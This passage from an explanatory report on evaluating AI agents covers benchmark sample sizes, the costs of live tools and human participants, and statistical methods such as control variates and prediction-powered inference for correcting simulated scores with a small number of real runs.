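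Miller advises that new tests have at least 1,000 questions, based on an example that needs 969. But the example sets ω² to 1/9, while its stated correlation of 0.5 gives 1/12. The correct value lowers the requirement to about 727 questions.

More attempts can't fully make up for too few tasks. The airline results in AgentNoiseBench appear to come from 12 tasks with four attempts each. Under the table's assumptions, such a test could reliably detect only drops of about 26 points or more, and unlimited attempts would lower that threshold only to about 10 points. These estimates are rough because the normal approximation works poorly with 12 tasks.

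An evaluator comparing two agents only on a fixed set of tasks needs less testing, because the variation between runs matters but the differences between tasks do not. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) calculates that detecting a 2-point improvement with 80 percent power takes nine complete passes over the benchmark for each agent. That is still expensive at several hundred dollars per pass, and the result may not hold for other tasks.

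### The further costs of live tools and people

Yue and colleagues call live services impractical for training because of their cost, instability and privacy risks. They built a simulator with 50,011 tools instead.

Evaluators lose runs when services are unstable. MCP-Injector tried to connect to 28 real tool servers and succeeded with 25. A service can also change between the clean and the noisy runs, which makes the two harder to compare, so evaluators have to alternate them over the same period.

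Side effects make tests on real systems hard to repeat. After an agent issues a refund in a real shop, someone has to restore the order and recover the money before the agent can try again, whereas a simulated shop only needs a fresh copy of its database. The problem is worse in training, because an agent makes many mistakes at first and needs to make them to learn.

Protecting customers' privacy adds work that isn't included in the price of a run. In a test with real customers, their names, addresses and orders may reach the agent's model provider, the grading model and the staff who check the grades. The company running the test has to get permission to share these details or remove them, and removing them can also remove information the agent needs.

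Using paid participants avoids some of these problems but is still expensive. At an assumed $5 per conversation, 1,570 conversations in each of two conditions would cost about $15,700. Some of that money would pay for unusable data. Zhou and colleagues tested their quality filter, a language model, on 51 conversations that a researcher had judged. The filter rejected 15 of them, including 6 that the researcher had accepted. At that rate, they would have had to collect about 700 conversations to keep 495.

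Developers also have to pay for new conversations with every new agent, because they can't reuse recordings of people the way they can rerun a simulated customer.

### Correcting simulated scores with real ones

A small number of real runs can still correct a large number of simulated ones. Statisticians have long used this idea under the name of control variates, and a newer version, prediction-powered inference, applies it to the predictions of machine-learning models. An evaluator would use it as follows:

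1. Run the agent on a large random sample of tasks in simulation.
2. Choose a few of these tasks at random and run them with real tools or people as well.
3. Use the paired results to measure how the simulation differs from reality, and adjust the real score with the extra simulated runs.

In symbols, with a weight λ,

estimate = real score + λ × (simulated score on the other tasks − simulated score on the paired tasks)

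Suppose an agent succeeds on 60 percent of 100 tasks with real people. In simulation, it succeeds on 72 percent of the same tasks and 70 percent of 2,000 others, so the 100 tasks were probably slightly easier than average. With λ = 0.5, the estimate is 60 + 0.5 × (70 − 72) = 59 percent. The simulated customers are too easy, but this error affects both simulated scores and cancels out when one is subtracted from the other.

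How much this helps depends on ρ, the correlation between simulated and real outcomes on the same tasks. With *n* real runs, *N* additional simulated tasks and the best choice of λ, the variance of the estimate is

variance = (variance with real runs alone) × (1 − ρ² × *N* / (*n* + *N*))

*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves this for control variates and applies the method to self-driving cars and four-legged robots. When simulated runs are plentiful, *N*/(*n* + *N*) is close to 1 and the factor becomes 1 − ρ², so a ρ of 0.5 reduces the real runs needed by 25 percent and a ρ of 0.9 by 81 percent. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) derives the same rule for the number of real observations a study needs. The best weight comes from *PPI++* (2023), an earlier paper on prediction-powered inference. *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic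 Feedback* (2025) applies the rule to chatbots, using a language model's preferences in place of simulated runs and human preferences in place of real ones.

A moderate correlation reduces the margin of error only a little. In the example above, 100 real runs alone give a 95 percent margin of error of 9.6 points. Adding the 2,000 simulated tasks reduces it to 8.4 points if ρ = 0.5 and to 4.6 points if ρ = 0.9.

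#### What correlation is realistic

A ρ of 0.9 is probably out of reach for most single runs of an agent, because chance affects each outcome. Suppose again that the tasks' true success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent. Even a perfect simulator, run enough times to give the exact success rate for every task, can't predict whether a particular real run will succeed. Its correlation with single real runs is 0.58, which saves a third of them. With only one simulated run per task, the correlation is 0.33 and the saving is 11 percent. Evaluators should therefore run each paired task many times in simulation, since simulated runs cost much less than real ones. Correlations can be higher if the agent nearly always succeeds on some tasks and nearly always fails on the rest.

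In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) tested two robot control programs on picking up and placing objects. For each estimate, they paired 60 real results with simulated ones and added hundreds or thousands of further simulations. They averaged the simulated results over slightly different starting positions.

The method saved a little over 25 and 20 percent of the real trials at correlations of 0.72 and 0.59, respectively, whereas the 1 − ρ² rule would allow savings of 52 and 35 percent. Part of the shortfall is because the method gives the simulated results full weight (λ = 1) and guarantees the stated error rate even for small samples. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) used the same approach for a different set of robot tasks.

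That caution about small samples is reasonable. *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows that when researchers use the same few real results to decide how heavily to weight the predictions, a standard formula always gives a smaller variance than real runs alone, even if the predictions are useless. An evaluator with 20 real conversations could easily believe that the simulation had helped when it hadn't.

The correction also applies only to an average, so developers can't tell from a corrected success rate of 59 percent whether one customer in a thousand receives someone else's refund. Luo and colleagues stress that developers still have to look for such rare, serious failures separately.

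### A smaller check with people

Zhou and colleagues propose a simpler way to combine the two kinds of test. Researchers would compare many agents in simulation, then have people repeat a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes easy and hard ones. They would report whether the agents' ranking and the main conclusions stay the same.

The same conversations can provide a correction as well as a check if the researchers choose tasks at random within each domain and level of difficulty, then weight each group by its share of all tasks. If they pick the tasks by hand, the correction could be wrong by an unknown amount. Covering several levels of difficulty is especially useful with simulated customers, which can make hard tasks too hard and moderate ones too easy.

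A small human trial works well for finding large errors. About 175 conversations with each of two agents are enough to detect a 15-point difference between them when their success rates are near 50 percent. Detecting a 5-point difference takes about 1,570 conversations with each agent, or about 1,050 if simulation reduces the number needed by a third. If the top agents in a simulated ranking are within a few points of each other, a small human trial is unlikely to settle their order.

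The saving may be even smaller for comparisons. Chen, Guo and Li show that when the same tasks are used in two conditions, the saving depends on the correlation between the simulated and real differences on each task. A simulator may predict very well which tasks are hard for both agents without predicting where one agent does better than the other. Likewise, for the robustness gap, the simulator has to predict which tasks become harder with noise.

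#### Why each agent needs its own correction

The error of a simulation depends partly on the agent, so measuring the correction once and applying it to every later agent would be much cheaper but can give wrong predictions. Suppose simulated customers give all their details at once, and two agents both succeed on 78 percent of simulated tasks. With people, the first agent asks good questions when information is missing and succeeds on 74 percent of tasks, while the second guesses and succeeds on 60 percent. A developer who measured the 4-point correction on the first agent would predict 74 percent for the second, which is 14 points too high.

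When Zhou and colleagues replaced GPT-5.2 with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent, the ranking of five simulated users by similarity to people stayed largely the same. They note that this doesn't show people would behave the same way with another agent, since they collected human data only with GPT-5.2 as the agent.

A simulation's usefulness can also change. One of Badithela and colleagues' experiments placed objects at four starting positions, one much harder than the others in both simulation and reality. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.59. Without the hard position, the same robot program's correlation fell to about −0.05, and the simulations saved no real trials. Most of the correlation had apparently come from the contrast between easy and hard positions. Similarly, the contrast between easy and hard tasks could disappear if a customer service agent learned to handle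 the hard ones.

Training in a simulator can also increase the error. An agent that practises with one simulated customer may learn habits that work only with that customer, such as never asking for an order number because the customer always volunteers it. Its simulated score then rises faster than its score with people, so a correction measured before training is too small.

Luo and colleagues note that logs from an earlier version of a system can replace the simulation if they correlate with the new version's results on the same tasks. A company could therefore use its previous agent's logs to reduce the number of real runs for the next one, but it would need some real runs with the new agent to measure that correlation.
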